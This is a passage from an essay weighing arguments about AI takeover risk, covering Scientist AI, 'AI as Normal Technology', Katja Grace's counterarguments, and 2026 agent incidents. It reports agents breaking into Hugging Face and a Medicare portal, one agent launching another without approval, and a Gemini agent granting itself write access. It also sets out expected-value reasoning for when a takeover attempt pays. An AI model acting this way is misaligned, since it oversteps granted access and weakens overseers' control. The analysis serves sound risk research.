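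Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system on a fixed objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, or restricting it to counterfactual questions. For example, the owner could ask what would happen to the supplier if nobody ever saw the system's answer.

This proposal relies on games in a different way from MIRI's essay. It tries to give a very knowledgeable system one of the properties that make AlphaZero safe, a score that its actions in the outside world cannot change. AlphaZero is also safe because it knows nothing beyond the board, and a Scientist AI would not have that protection. Its answers would also reach people who act on them. The design might remove the system's own reasons to seek control, but it could not stop an impatient user from connecting it to a program that carries out whatever it recommends. The combination would then be an agent, as with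 Drexler's services.

### A world full of friction

Sceptics used to reply more simply that methods from games fail in a world without perfect simulators or clear objectives, an argument familiar from Quanta Magazine's 2018 article. This was a poor forecast of what AI would be able to do. Developers got around the lack of a simulator by training models on text, and by 2026 agents were completing long programming tasks and breaking into real companies. The world still has no perfect simulator or complete objective, which makes agents hard to test beforehand and hard to instruct, but no longer prevents them from acting in it.

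In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are sceptical of catastrophe without assuming that AI will stay weak. They expect AI to be "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform society. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

Part of their case concerns speed. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, as a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains. Building a new language model is an invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion, which depends on slow social processes. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan notes that most knowledge work is now done through the internet, but that this shift took a few decades and had only small effects on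 productivity.

The other part concerns how much intelligence can achieve. Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". In chess, people are limited by how much they can compute, so a faster machine plays much better. He thinks the limits in writing are intrinsic to the task, and that missing knowledge limits medical research. For example, thinking faster doesn't reveal what a drug does to patients over five years.

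These limits also apply to MIRI's nation of fast scientists. Suppose a plan requires a year of thinking and 20 weeks of waiting for deliveries, experiments and other people's replies. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking would take less than an hour, but the plan would still take 20 weeks. During that time, people might notice and intervene. MIRI answers that an ASI would choose plans with less waiting. That is a fair point, but nobody knows how much waiting the fastest successful plan would involve.

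A reply on LessWrong, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually. It denies that gradual effects make a technology continuous with earlier ones, or that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also compares how the argument may age to the history of chess, and says some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

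Diffusion is slow because firms need training, contracts and permission before they adopt a tool. But these requirements restrain agents that break in much less than agents that act through ordinary channels. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they reached its servers within days, without Hugging Face having to adopt anything. On the other hand, many of the year's failures involved flaws that engineers already know how to fix, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar methods can provide much of the control needed.

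They don't expect any single AI system to settle the matter. Interest in their essay grew after the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, but they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who changed their minds because of one model might not quite understand the thesis. They call the thesis a worldview, and admit that opposing worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them.

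### Weak goals, short goals and the price of control

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether capable systems would try to gain control. The standard argument that they would is most convincing for a system that always does whatever maximises a fixed score. Grace thinks many useful systems would instead be *weak pseudo-agents*, which push towards an outcome only in familiar circumstances. Her example is a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then do Y". It might tidy very well without ever looking for a new way to do it, because none of its rules leads it to. She suspects that many buyers would prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

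A system that maximises something may still have only short-term goals. Grace observes that someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to play better chess later. Omohundro's robot sought money for chess books and tutors only because it expected to play many more games.

Gallow also argued that even for an agent with a long-term goal, a useful means may not be worth the effort. Taking over the universe would presumably help Grace find romance, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. Suppose an agent can get 100 units of what it wants by ordinary means, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. If control would bring 1,000 units, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If control would bring only 110 units, the chance has to be above about 91 per cent. So an agent that can get almost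 everything it wants by cooperating with people has little reason to fight them unless it is nearly certain to win. MIRI expects an ASI to be nearly certain to win, so much of the disagreement is about that probability.

Grace doubts that intelligence alone would make the risk so high. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the help of the extraordinary mathematician John von Neumann. She infers that a machine somewhat smarter than any person would still be far less capable than a whole society. The fast nation MIRI describes is meant to be the size of a society, so her objection is strongest against a single system slightly above human level. She grants that AI systems with as much combined ability as a million human civilisations probably could take over.

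Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, accumulate resources, and can do things that no individual can, but few people expect them to end the human race. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or alert the authorities. Grace argues that the argument about AI must then include this difference as a premise. The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to accept that premise, since the investigators found no agent that alerted anyone.

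Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Readers of her essay add that competition will favour stronger agents, because an AI told to be the best possible investor should earn more than one told to invest like a person. Another reader notes that a short time horizon protects people less as AI gets faster, because a fast system can do a lot of damage in a short time.

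Events since 2022 have supported these replies on one point. Grace described a possible future in which most customers wanted systems that turn an input into an output, such as text into a picture, without pursuing a goal. Companies now sell agents and want them to finish longer tasks. However, Claudius and the confused models in the vending-machine trials were weak pseudo-agents of the kind she had in mind, and later models pursued profit more steadily because developers had improved them. No model in those trials tried to make itself more consistent. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

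### Whether narrow systems would be enough

If the danger comes from general agents with long-term goals, people could decline to build them and use narrower systems instead. A program that predicts protein structures, for example, needs neither money nor long-term plans. Grace gives the best general reason to think that people might lose little by doing this: agents should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, and those people become more capable as the tools improve. An agent that made pictures in 2022 would have worked much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with an image generator.

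Keeping a person in charge slows some tasks much more than others. If consulting a tool and checking its answer takes ten minutes, that adds about 0.1 per cent to a decision that takes a month of working days, but triples the time needed for a five-minute reply to a customer. On this reasoning, science, medicine and major investments could rely on tools, while agents would keep a large advantage in fast, repetitive work. Grace also allows that an agent may make better choices along the way because it considers the final goal at each step. She adds that some abilities may be impossible to train without producing an agent.

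One reader objects that if an AI outperforms a person, two AIs will outperform a person working with an AI, because the person will only slow things down. This will be true of some tasks, but the reader overlooks lack of trust, which Grace counts as a serious handicap for agents. An owner who can't tell what an agent will do may reasonably prefer to keep a person involved, even if the work is slower, especially when a mistake would be expensive.

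The harder problem is that narrow systems protect people only if nobody builds dangerous agents. MIRI makes this point about cautious projects, which can stop their own work but not anyone else's. Even if tools could provide 90 per cent of the benefit, a company might build an agent for the remaining 10 per cent, and the harm from a takeover would fall on everyone. Arguing for narrow systems therefore mainly means arguing for a policy, which lowers the risk only to the extent that companies and governments adopt it.

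### What nobody has observed

No known agent has taken lasting control of anything important from the people responsible for it. In the incidents of 2026, people regained control by cutting off the agents' access or ending the runs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues detected no catastrophic scheming and no explicit case of an agent protecting its goal from change. They also found no agent hiding its abilities in a test or pretending to share its trainers' aims, though they would not expect to see either in ordinary use.

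They did find small examples of agents gaining access or help that nobody had approved. An agent called JARVIS created and launched a second agent, VISION, without asking, because it had too much to do. A Gemini agent gave itself permission to change files it was only allowed to read. Both resemble items on Omohundro's list, but each agent seems to have acquired the extra capacity for its current task, and neither is known to have kept it for later use.

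MIRI expects that systems too weak to win will fail or behave well, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to stay under control. Both therefore expected no takeover by 2026, so the lack of one barely favours either side. Evidence about the intermediate steps would better distinguish the two views. MIRI's comparison with Stockfish would look weaker if agents became more capable and still stopped when told to, and stronger if they increasingly hid their actions to keep access after a task had ended.

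That kind of evidence is useful only if people can see what agents are doing. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. OpenAI took nearly two months to find its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, even though the agent had made no known effort to hide.
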